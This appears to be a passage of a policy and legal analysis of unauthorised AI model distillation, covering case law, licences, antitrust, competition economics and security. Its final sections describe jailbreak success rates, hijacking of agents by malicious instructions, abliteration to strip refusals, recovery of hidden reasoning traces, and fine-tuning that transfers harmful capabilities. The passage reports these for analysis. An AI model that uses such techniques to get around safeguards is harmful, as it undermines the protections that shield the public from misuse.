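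Ross therefore used a contractor to turn a competitor's work into questions with graded answers, much as a distiller does. Its search engine returned only passages from public court opinions, not headnotes. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas nevertheless found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, about a tenth of the 21,787 in dispute, and that the copying was not fair use. Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* describes this as the first American decision on fair use in AI training. On fair use, the nature of the headnotes and the amount taken favoured Ross, but the purpose and the market effect counted against it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that Bibas saw a threat to Westlaw's business and to the potential market for licensing headnotes as training data.

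The federal appeals court in Philadelphia affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had openly aimed to replace Westlaw, had advertised against it at similar prices and had won over some of Westlaw's law-firm customers. The appeal covered only originality and fair use, so the decision does not by itself end the lawsuit.

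Market harm seems to have been decisive. In April 2026 the same court had found probable fair use in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, where a website republished whole technical standards that governments had written into building codes. The law firm Sterne Kessler attributes the difference partly to ASTM's failure to prove that the website had taken its customers. A distilled model that competes with its teacher at a lower price looks more like Ross than UpCodes.

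That would help a provider only if it owned a copyright, and human editors, not a model, wrote Westlaw's headnotes. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, also noted that Ross's engine was not generative and that the headnotes showed little creativity. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning in suits about generative models anyway. Madigan (2026), who writes for a group of rights holders, expects the decision to hurt companies that train such models, in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Those companies include the providers who complain of distillation, so a broad reading of the decision would probably hurt them more than it helped.

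Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. A headnote has to restate a point of law accurately, so its writer has little choice of wording. There is often even less choice in how to write the answer to a mathematics problem, so merger would limit the protection of many model answers used for distillation even if a person had written them.

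### Trade secrets

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a plaintiff must identify information that is valuable because others do not know it, and show that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret. It must also show that the defendant acquired the information by improper means, such as theft, bribery or misrepresentation, or used or disclosed it knowing that someone had acquired it that way. The Act expressly allows reverse engineering, so a distiller would argue that it studied a product it had paid for.

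That defence is much weaker for someone who got in with false accounts. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that taking so many by bot could count as improper means and that the collection as a whole could still be a trade secret. The same court upheld a finding of liability in 2024.

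A plaintiff alleging distillation would also have to identify its trade secret. Ordinary answers are a poor candidate, because the provider sells them to anyone who asks. The weights are secret, but the distiller never sees them. Variant says that no court has held that answers collected at scale can substitute for the secrets behind them, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* also calls the question novel.

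Hidden reasoning traces are a stronger candidate for trade secret protection because providers deliberately withhold them. If Anthropic proved its allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek used thinking signatures to recover them, it could show that it tried to keep the traces secret and that the labs used a trick to get them. The labs might reply that a trace about one coding problem reveals nothing about how Anthropic built Claude. Anthropic would then rely on *Compulife* to argue that a large collection has a value that single traces lack. In *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, filed in 2025 on a related theory, the medical AI company OpenEvidence alleges that a competitor used false medical credentials to extract the hidden instructions behind its product.

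AI companies increasingly sue over trade secrets because other intellectual property law offers them little protection, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. The suits often fail for lack of detail. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI over information from former xAI employees. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. A provider with logs of a lab's requests could meet that requirement more easily than xAI could, if it could show that the accounts belonged to the lab.

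### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it unlawful to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. A company can sue if it suffered a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who was allowed to use a database did not exceed his authorised access by searching it for an improper purpose. A customer with a valid account who trains a model in breach of the provider's terms probably also does not violate the Act.

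Using a service after being banned from it can count as unauthorised access. Power Ventures, a company that combined people's social media accounts, used Facebook with its own users' permission. Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network addresses, and Power switched to new ones. In 2016 the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that Power had acted without authorisation from the time it received the letter, despite its users' consent. By the same reasoning, a reseller's willingness to supply accounts would not help a banned lab. The court also said that breaking terms of use does not by itself make access unauthorised.

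The strength of a claim therefore depends largely on how the lab got access. Stolen API keys give the clearest claim, because the lab never had permission from the provider or the keys' owners. The claim is also strong if the lab opened false accounts after learning it was banned, but weaker if it opened them before anyone had told it to stay away. A general policy of not selling in China might count as refusing permission, but a letter telling a named company that it has no permission is much better evidence.

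Plaintiffs have lost cases because they could not meet the 5,000-dollar threshold, even though it looks low. Some courts require harm to the computers themselves, which paid API requests do not cause. Others count the cost of investigating the intrusion and improving defences. In the Power case, Facebook met the threshold with the hours its employees spent responding. A provider could also sue for trespass to its servers, but it would struggle to show interference because it sells the capacity that a distiller uses.

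### Payment fraud

Using a stolen credit card is a crime whatever the buyer does with the purchase, so prosecutors would not have to prove distillation. A federal statute on "access devices" covers anyone who knowingly uses stolen card numbers or similar credentials to obtain at least $1,000 worth of goods or services in a year. API keys probably qualify, since they give access to an account that is charged for services. The provider or the cardholder can also sue for fraud under state law.

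A lab's best defence is that it dealt with a proxy service and did not know how the service paid for access. This is plausible, because these services have many other customers and keep their methods secret. Prices far below the provider's own, or messages about replacing blocked cards, would suggest that the lab knew.

A provider may lose no money on a sale to a lab that lied about its identity but paid in full. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who obtains money through a material lie can commit federal wire fraud without intending to cause a net loss. But distillers obtain a service, so a court would have to decide whether access to a model counts as property. Just Security considers the computer fraud law a more direct fit than trade secret charges for criminal cases built on false credentials.

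### When the teacher's licence allows it

Distilling an open-weight model raises few of these problems. A lab runs the model on its own computers, so it needs no account with the developer, and published weights are not secret. The remaining question is whether the licence allows distillation, and several popular licences do.

| Model family | Licence | Training another model on its answers | Other main conditions |
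|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | DeepSeek expressly allows it | Keep the copyright notice |
| Qwen, most open-weight versions up to Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Keep notices and mark changed files |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba's own | Allowed, but a published student must credit Qwen | Separate licence above 100 million monthly users |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Allowed | Display the name in very large commercial products |
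| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | No ban among the conditions that Variant describes | Separate deal for companies that host models and have over 20 million dollars in annual revenue |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Meta's own | Forbidden, except to improve Llama itself | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users |
| Llama 3.1 and later | Meta's own | Allowed, but a published student's name must begin with "Llama" | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users |

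Alibaba's licensing terms used to be stricter. Its 2023 licence for early Qwen models forbade using their output to improve other companies' language models, much as Anthropic's terms do now. Alibaba's recent top models, such as Qwen4-Max, are closed, so the open licences do not cover them.

Henderson and Lemley warn that open licences depend on copyright in the weights. If the weights have no copyright, a developer may be unable to enforce conditions such as naming the student "Llama", at least against someone who never agreed to them. A lack of copyright would therefore weaken Meta's and Moonshot's claims as well as Anthropic's.

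An open-weight model may have been trained on the outputs of a closed one without permission. Variant says that the American company Thinking Machines distilled open Chinese models to build Inkling. If any of those models had been trained on Claude's outputs, Anthropic would have little recourse against Thinking Machines, which did not need Anthropic's service or consent to distill them. Copyright could apply even without a contract, but Anthropic probably has no copyright to assert.

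### Suing a company in China

An American court needs jurisdiction over the lab. If the provider proves that the lab's own staff opened the accounts, their acceptance of its terms can count as the lab's consent to a court named in those terms. Otherwise the provider must show that the lab aimed its conduct at the United States. A million requests to an American service would be good evidence of that. Federal trade secret law can also apply to conduct abroad if an act in the United States furthered the misappropriation. The appeals court in Chicago relied on this rule in 2024 in Motorola's case against the Chinese radio maker Hytera.

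China's Ministry of Justice normally has to deliver the lawsuit papers, which can take many months. Getting the lab's training records would be harder still, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. An American judge can penalise a lab that withholds records, or enter judgment against one that never appears in court, so a provider could win without proving in the usual way that the lab trained on its model's outputs.

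Collecting on a judgment depends on where the lab has assets. Alibaba has shares on the New York Stock Exchange and runs a cloud business in the United States, so it has more to lose there than a lab with few foreign operations. China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments, but Chinese courts have enforced some American commercial judgments since 2017. The Supreme People's Court's guidance on enforcing foreign judgments, issued at the end of 2021, does not cover intellectual property or unfair competition. A provider seeking to collect in China would therefore do better with a plain contract judgment than with a trade secret one. Just Security expects criminal indictments to be hard to enforce as well.

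### Suing under Chinese law

A provider could also sue in China under the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which took effect on 15 October 2025. The law forbids businesses from obtaining or using another business's lawfully held data through fraud, coercion or the evasion of technical measures, where this harms that business and disrupts market competition. False accounts and techniques for exposing hidden reasoning seem to count as improper methods. The provider would still have to persuade a court that its model's answers count as its data and that it suffered harm. Harm may be hard to show for a company like Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China.

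Chinese courts have already protected a model under this law. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, the company that runs the Chinese version of TikTok, in a dispute over a filter that turns faces into cartoons. It found that the operator of the B612 camera app had competed unfairly by copying the structure and parameters of Douyin's model. The decision is good authority against renamed copies but weaker authority against distillation, because a student model has its own weights.

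AI output can get copyright protection more easily in China than in the United States. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an image that a man had made with Stable Diffusion, because he had chosen and refined the prompts. But the court treated the user as the author, so in a distillation dispute the copyright might belong to the lab accused of copying, since it wrote the prompts.

### The EU and the UK

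European law gives providers a better contract claim than American law does. *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) concerned a price-comparison website that had copied flight data against Ryanair's terms. The EU's highest court held that EU database law does not limit an owner's freedom to restrict the use of data by contract when neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects that data. The lack of copyright in a model's answers, which weakens a training ban in an American court, would therefore not help a distiller in the same way in the EU. National contract law and EU competition law would still apply.

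The EU database right probably does not cover a model's answers. It protects investment in gathering existing data, and in 2004 the EU's Court of Justice refused to extend it to data that the owner had created. EU trade secret law allows reverse engineering unless the person doing it has a valid duty not to, so a contract can remove that defence.

The UK inherited these rules, and its copyright law also protects computer-generated works that have no human author. The rights go to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work. The government has consulted on abolishing this protection. A provider might qualify as the owner of its model's answers, but it would have transferred the rights if its terms assign the answers to the customer.

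### An invented case

Suppose that Alder, a provider in California, has terms like Anthropic's and does not sell in China. Lantern, a lab in Shanghai, does the following:

- Lantern's staff open 500 accounts under false names and collect 3 million exchanges.
- Alder closes the accounts and writes to Lantern, withdrawing any permission to use its service. The staff open 800 more accounts and collect another 8 million exchanges.
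- During this second period, Lantern uses a flaw to recover 200,000 hidden reasoning traces.
- Lantern sends a million exchanges through stolen API keys that a reseller supplied, and buys 2 million transcripts from another reseller's ordinary customers.
- Lantern trains a model on all of this and publishes it under the MIT licence. Cobalt, a startup in Texas, trains its own model on the answers that Lantern's model gives.

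Lantern paid Alder 550,000 dollars for the 11 million exchanges through its own accounts, at 5 cents each. Alder refunded 50,000 dollars to the owners of the stolen keys and spent 200,000 dollars on its investigation.

| Conduct | Alder's best claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million exchanges before the letter | Breach of the access terms | Small provable loss |
| 8 million exchanges after it | Computer fraud | Some courts may not count the cost of investigating |
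| 200,000 hidden traces | Trade secrets | No court has decided whether traces qualify |
| Stolen keys | Computer fraud and payment fraud | Alder must show that Lantern knew |
| 2 million bought transcripts | Interference with the reseller's contract | Lantern never agreed to terms for these, and may not have caused the breach |
| Training the model | Breach of the training terms | Preemption, and proof that Lantern used the answers |
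| Cobalt's training | Probably none | Cobalt had no dealings with Alder |

Alder's most secure claims would recover about 250,000 dollars for its refunds and investigation costs. The trade secret claim could be worth far more, because a court can award what the defendant gained. If each hidden trace saved Lantern from buying a human solution at the 50 dollars assumed earlier, its gain was 10 million dollars. If the conduct was wilful and malicious, the court could add as much as twice that amount, for a total of 30 million.

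Alder must first prove that Lantern controlled the accounts. If a Lantern engineer's work address appears on 40 accounts that share a payment card and an unusual instruction with the rest, a judge would probably find that it did. If the only link is that the requests came through a proxy service popular in Shanghai, Alder would probably lose on every claim against Lantern.

If Alder wins but Lantern has no assets outside China, Alder may be unable to collect the 30 million dollars. Alder could instead sue in Shanghai over the false accounts and the hidden traces. A judgment there would be enforceable, but Alder would have to prove harm in a market where it does not sell. Neither court could recall the weights that Cobalt and others had already downloaded.

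## Weighing the effects on competition

Unauthorised distillation can take customers away from a model's owner and give those customers a similar model for less money. A court looks mostly at the owner's loss. For the public, it matters more whether the loss is large enough to stop companies from building better models.

### What a lead is worth

The argument for protecting the leader resembles the argument for patents. A company will not pay for development if its rivals can have the result at once for very little. Intellectual property law does little to protect a closed model's capabilities, so the owner recovers its costs mainly while nobody else can match the model. Fudan University's critique of American policy accepts this logic, stating that cheap distillation turns a huge initial investment from an advantage into a drag on returns. But it presents this as the companies' motive for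 seeking government help, not as a reason to give it.

Suppose a company spends 1 billion dollars developing a model that earns 150 million dollars a month while it leads and nothing once a rival matches it. If the lead lasts seven months, the model brings in 1.05 billion dollars, a profit of 50 million. If distillers catch up after four months, it brings in 600 million and the company loses 400 million. A company that expected this loss would not build the model.

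The result depends on more than the length of the lead. In general,

$$\text{profit} = E\,(L + rM) - C$$

where E is monthly earnings during the lead, L is the lead in months, C is the cost of development, and r is the share of E that the company keeps for M months after a rival catches up. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption, in millions of dollars | Seven-month lead | Four-month lead |
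|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 profit | 400 loss |
| The company keeps a quarter of its earnings for a year after a rival catches up | 500 profit | 50 profit |
| 400 million of the cost also pays for the next model | 450 profit | 0 |
| Running the model uses up 40 percent of the 150 million | 370 loss | 640 loss |
| Another American lab matches the model after three months without copying it | 550 loss | 550 loss |

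Keeping a quarter of the earnings for a year is worth as much as three more months in the lead. Keeping that much seems realistic, because businesses don't replace a supplier immediately and some will not use a Chinese model at any price. The last row may matter most, because OpenAI's and Google's best models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's index in December 2025, so an American rival may often end a lead before any distiller does. A copy at a tenth of the price could still do more damage than an equally good rival that charges similar prices.

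The example is not a forecast. Epoch AI's seven-month average gap covers a period when some distillation was probably already happening, so copying may already have shortened the lead to seven months. If it had shortened the lead from ten months, the company's profit would have fallen from $500 million to $50 million, and it would still have built the model. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is the only missed release that anyone has blamed on safeguards against distillation, and it was delayed by one or two months. In the example, a delay of that length is worth $150 million to $300 million to the company.

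### What users gain

Suppose the copy in the example costs a tenth as much as the original and every customer switches to it. During the three months cut from the leader's lead, customers pay 45 million dollars instead of 450 million. The leader loses 450 million, but its customers save 405 million, and people who could not afford the original can now use the copy. If the leader had foreseen the loss and cancelled the project, customers would have had neither model. Copying therefore helps users most when the company would have built the model anyway.

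Real price differences are about this large. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost 3.48 dollars per million output tokens when it came out in April 2026, according to Fudan University. Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor, cost 2.50 dollars, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. *Cursor’s new coding model rides on Kimi K2.5* listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 25 dollars. A business using 2 billion output tokens a month would pay 50,000 dollars for Opus, 6,960 for V4-Pro and 5,000 for Composer 2.

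Prices per token can mislead, because a weaker model may need more tokens or attempts to finish a job. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5, which costs the same as Composer 2, came third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents and second on cost per task. In that case, most of the saving per token remained when cost was measured per task.

Unauthorised distillation explains only some of these savings. Chinese labs have also found ways to run models with less computing power, and anyone can host an open-weight model, which pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Users would keep those benefits if unauthorised distillation stopped, though open models might improve more slowly.

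### Who the no-competition clauses restrain

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones, but their clauses differ in breadth.

| Company | What customers may not build | Exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Any competing product or service, including AI models | Anything that Anthropic expressly approves |
| OpenAI | AI models that compete with its products and services | Models that classify or organise data, if the customer keeps them in-house, and fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service |
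| Google | Models that compete with its Gemini API or AI Studio | None |

The wording comes from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. Google's earlier *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) went further and barred customers from using the services to develop any machine learning models, competing or not. Such restrictions are also common outside AI. ConductAtlas' *No Use of Output to Compete with OpenAI* counts clauses of this general type on 282 of the 352 platforms whose terms it tracks.

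Neither Anthropic's clause nor OpenAI's defines what it means to compete. A legal start-up might use GPT's answers to train a small model that sorts contracts by type. OpenAI allows this if the start-up keeps the model to itself. If the start-up sells the model, the exception no longer applies, and it has to guess whether OpenAI would consider it a competitor. Anthropic's clause is even harder to interpret. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so a literal reading of the clause could cover any customer that builds one with Claude, although the same terms invite customers to build products on Claude.

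That risk is serious for start-ups because Anthropic can suspend an account as soon as it reasonably believes the customer has broken the clause. A start-up whose product runs on Claude could lose its business long before an arbitrator heard the case.

The damages a customer risks depend on the developer's contract. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's agreement lifts the bar on lost profits when a customer breaks its restrictions, and removes the cap on liability for wilful misconduct. California law does not normally let a party limit its liability for fraud, so Anthropic's limit mainly protects customers who signed up under their real names.

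The clauses therefore restrain the companies that are easiest to sue and collect from. An American start-up signs under its own name and has assets that a creditor can seize. Anthropic's terms require it to arbitrate in San Francisco, and a European start-up to arbitrate in Dublin. A lab in China that uses false accounts is hard to sue and harder to collect from. Whether or not a court would enforce the clauses, an honest start-up's lawyers will probably tell it to obey them.

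In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which invests in AI start-ups, objects that American companies may lawfully learn from Chinese open models but not directly from GPT or Claude. Chinese labs allegedly gain American capabilities for those open models through unauthorised distillation. Sequoia proposes that the leading labs sell training rights to vetted companies in the United States and allied countries. The labs could meter and audit the use, offer only older models and withhold the most sensitive biological and hacking skills.

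In the example, each month of lead is worth 150 million dollars, so the leader would want about that much for such rights if they let its rivals catch up a month sooner. Selling rights to a model that rivals had already matched would cost it almost nothing, but by then a free open-weight model might be as good, in which case buyers would be paying mainly for legal certainty and an American supplier. Sequoia's proposal would help competition most when it cost the leader most, which may be why none of the three companies' standard terms offers such rights.

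A good argument for keeping the clauses is that without them, any well-funded American rival could openly buy a large fine-tuning set, since a million answers of 2,000 tokens each cost only about $50,000. A narrower clause might keep most of that protection. For example, it could forbid only the training of general-purpose models and allow the contract sorter.

### Two American products built on Kimi

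Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026. According to the company's *Inkling* (2026), it trained the model from scratch, with 45 trillion tokens of pre-training. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the last phase of training used data from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to the researcher Sebastian Raschka, supervised fine-tuning began with these models' answers, and most of the post-training computing power then went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts.

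Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists synthetic data among the training sources without naming Kimi, and its *Training Data Documentation* says only that the company generates and uses such data. "From scratch" is accurate for Inkling's weights but leaves out Kimi's role as the teacher.

The model card also shows how far that help and the company's own training took a newcomer.

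| Test | Kimi K2.5 (a teacher) | Inkling | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 76.8% | 77.6% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working through a command line) | 51.3% | 63.8% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (specialist science) | 87.9% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 92.6% |

Inkling roughly matched its teacher on two tests and clearly beat it on the third, but it trailed the best closed model on all three. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Thinking Machines built it in less than nine months. This is good evidence that lawful distillation helps new developers enter the market, although the company also had Nvidia's latest hardware, which most start-ups lack.

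Inkling does not clearly support Sequoia's view that American skills are returning to the United States through China. Panfilov and colleagues found signs of Claude Opus's style in Kimi K3 but not in Inkling. Inkling learned from the older K2.5, so anything K3 got from Opus may not have reached Inkling.

Composer 2 is a different case because Cursor started from Kimi's weights rather than just collecting its answers. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, but developers found the name "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the software's responses. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", eWeek reported. According to Fudan University, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the model had gone into the base. Cursor now names the base. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes further pre-training on code, starting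 from Kimi K2.5, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning.

Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) has a modified MIT licence, which allows companies to build on the model, but Cursor made the mistake of not crediting it.

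The base gave Cursor a strong model without the cost of pre-training one, but the company may not keep it. In August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had bought the company and that Cursor would have access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor's maker later told two House committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. By the end of November, Cursor had become Grok Build, named after SpaceX's own models, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). A start-up without such an owner would find Chinese models much harder to replace. Sequoia reports that Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 69 percent of new adaptations of open models in February 2026, up from 1 percent in January 2024.

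### The charge of double standards

Critics say the accusers built their models on other people's work. Their main example is Anthropic's library of pirated books, which allegedly held about 7 million copies. When Anthropic accused three Chinese labs in February, Elon Musk wrote, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??" Writers at Fudan University add that American researchers distilled American models without anyone calling it theft, citing Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, both trained on text from OpenAI's models.

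Anthropic replies that distillation itself is legitimate but these labs' methods were not. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that it objects to their networks of fake accounts, breach of its terms and evasion of its ban on sales to China. Alpaca fits the legitimate side of this distinction fairly well, since its developers published what they had done and limited the model to academic research, partly because of OpenAI's terms.

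Anthropic asks the public to judge the Chinese labs by how they obtained their data. By that standard, Anthropic's own pirated library was also wrong, as the judge in the authors' case found. Anthropic's piracy does not excuse the Chinese labs' conduct, but it weakens the company's claim to speak for creators.

The charge is harder to answer when it concerns permission. American labs say fair use lets them train on writers' work without their permission, while the labs' own contracts forbid others to train on their models' answers. The labs can point out that their customers accepted those terms and that most writers on the web had no contract with them. But Anthropic is also fighting Reddit's attempt to enforce its user agreement, which makes it harder for Anthropic to insist that others follow its own terms.

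Fudan University also cites Composer 2 as proof that American companies distil Chinese models. That example is wrong, since Cursor built the model on Kimi's weights with Moonshot's approval. Inkling is a real example of an American company distilling a Chinese model, but the licence allowed it, so it does not show a double standard either.

There is some evidence, but not much, that American labs have distilled one another without permission. The strongest is Musk's admission in court that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's technology, though he gave no dates or amounts. The Allen Institute's Olmo also learned partly from closed models, but the institute is a non-profit research group and not much of a commercial rival. Providers have not named any American lab in the traffic counts they have published. Outsiders cannot tell whether American labs do less unauthorized distillation or providers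 prefer to settle quietly with companies they can sue.

### What rivals may agree on

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, yet they share information about distillers through the Frontier Model Forum. Fudan University notes that this role was not part of the Forum's publicly stated agenda when the three companies and Microsoft founded it in 2023. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a House subcommittee in June that all six members had joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), he also asked for clear guidance on what antitrust law lets companies share, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

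American antitrust law is stricter about agreements between competitors than about decisions each makes alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price fixing outright and weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 statute exempted such sharing from antitrust law, but Congress gave it an expiry date and has since extended it for short periods. Stolen API keys clearly fit the idea of a cyber threat, but a customer who pays in full and trains a rival model on the outputs may not.

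A joint refusal to deal is much riskier, even when it targets copying. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was unlawful and would have been even if the copying itself broke the law.

| What the providers might do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share stolen card details, network addresses and patterns of false accounts | Low | Helps each company detect fraud and reveals little about prices or plans |
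| Decide separately whether to ban an account that another company has flagged | Low to moderate | Lawful if each really decides for itself |
| Share customers' names, spending or prices | High | Could help rivals coordinate prices or divide customers |
| Agree that all of them will refuse to serve a named lab | High | Resembles the designers' boycott |
| Agree on common no-competition clauses | High | Removes competition over the terms on offer |

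These ratings are predictions, because no court has ruled on such an arrangement between AI companies. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which helps explain Meserole's request. European Union law also forbids competitors from coordinating, and exchanging sensitive commercial information can be enough to break it.

Sharing can also hurt an innocent company. If one provider wrongly flags a start-up whose coding agents send heavy, repetitive traffic, and the other two act on the flag without checking, the start-up loses access to three of the leading suppliers at once. If each provider reviewed its own records before banning an account, it would catch more of these mistakes and have a better defence against a boycott claim.

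The same rules apply to Sequoia's proposal. Each lab may generally refuse on its own to sell training rights to start-ups, but the three would risk an antitrust case if they agreed to refuse.

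## Weighing the security risks

American officials and AI companies also object to unauthorised distillation on security grounds. They make three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that copied models lack the teacher model's safeguards, that copying helps the Chinese military, and that Chinese labs exposed their own customers' data while collecting answers.

### What a student learns and what it misses

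To protect a closed model, its developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests and runs software on its own servers that screens requests and blocks suspicious accounts. A distiller cannot copy that software, and the student model runs on computers the developer doesn't control. The student can learn to refuse from distillation only if its training examples include refusals. A lab that collects answers about coding and mathematics sees few refusals and normally discards them, because a refusal fails any check for a correct answer. The *Issue Brief* (2026) on adversarial distillation from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that distilled models keep strong coding abilities "while having learned little, if any, of the safety training". The lab can still train its student to refuse afterwards, as it would any other model.

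Anthropic also says its own research found that a distilled model could help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either subject. It published no details of the experiment, as with its general finding of uplift.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) provides evidence that dangerous abilities can pass from one model to another through distillation. Researchers collected a leading model's answers about harmless chemicals and fine-tuned four open-weight models on them, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models became better at writing instructions for extremely harmful tasks. The researchers also trained on text written by an open-weight model, to separate the leading model's contribution from the general effect of fine-tuning. Better screening of harmful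 requests would not have stopped them, because they made none. However, they started with versions of the open-weight models that never refuse, so the experiment does not show that distillation removes safeguards.

### Government tests of Chinese models

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. The American models answered 8 percent. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

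Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Public attacks designed to hijack an agent never worked on it. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, for which the testers stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

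CAISI tested the American models with their developers' screening software switched on, as the public gets them. It ran GLM-5.2 from the published weights on its own servers, without any screening Z.AI applies to the service it hosts. This is a fair comparison of what a malicious user can get, but not of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

None of these tests compares a distilled model with an otherwise identical undistilled one, so they cannot show that copying weakened the safeguards. If anything, they suggest that a lab's own safety training matters more. Panfilov and colleagues found signs of Claude Opus's style in GLM-5.2 but not in DeepSeek's V3.1, yet GLM-5.2 seems to refuse far more than DeepSeek's 2025 models did. The two CAISI tests used different questions, so their refusal rates are only roughly comparable.

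Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attacks or break into a simulated network, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. K3 was limited by its ability instead. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest American models did so with an average of 20 of them.

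The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, the leading American models reached step 28.5, K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, but evidently a model that anyone can download can sometimes take over a small, poorly protected network without human help.

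The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking, since a student learns little about a subject from a teacher that refuses to discuss it. If so, a teacher's safeguards partly carry over as gaps in the student's ability. Anthropic's account of Zhipu (Z.AI) is consistent with this. It says Zhipu employees gave up on Fable's hacking answers and chose other models expressly because they thought those models' safeguards were weaker. They probably would not have switched if harmless answers were just as useful. Training on general answers may make a student somewhat better at hacking, while training on answers about hacking may make it much better.

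### Why refusals matter less once weights are public

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals. One method, called abliteration, finds the internal pattern that leads the model to refuse and edits the weights to suppress it. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Abliteration also works on open-weight models that were not distilled from closed ones. Refusals still stop casual misuse, but they are a weak obstacle to a determined attacker, whether or not they survived distillation.

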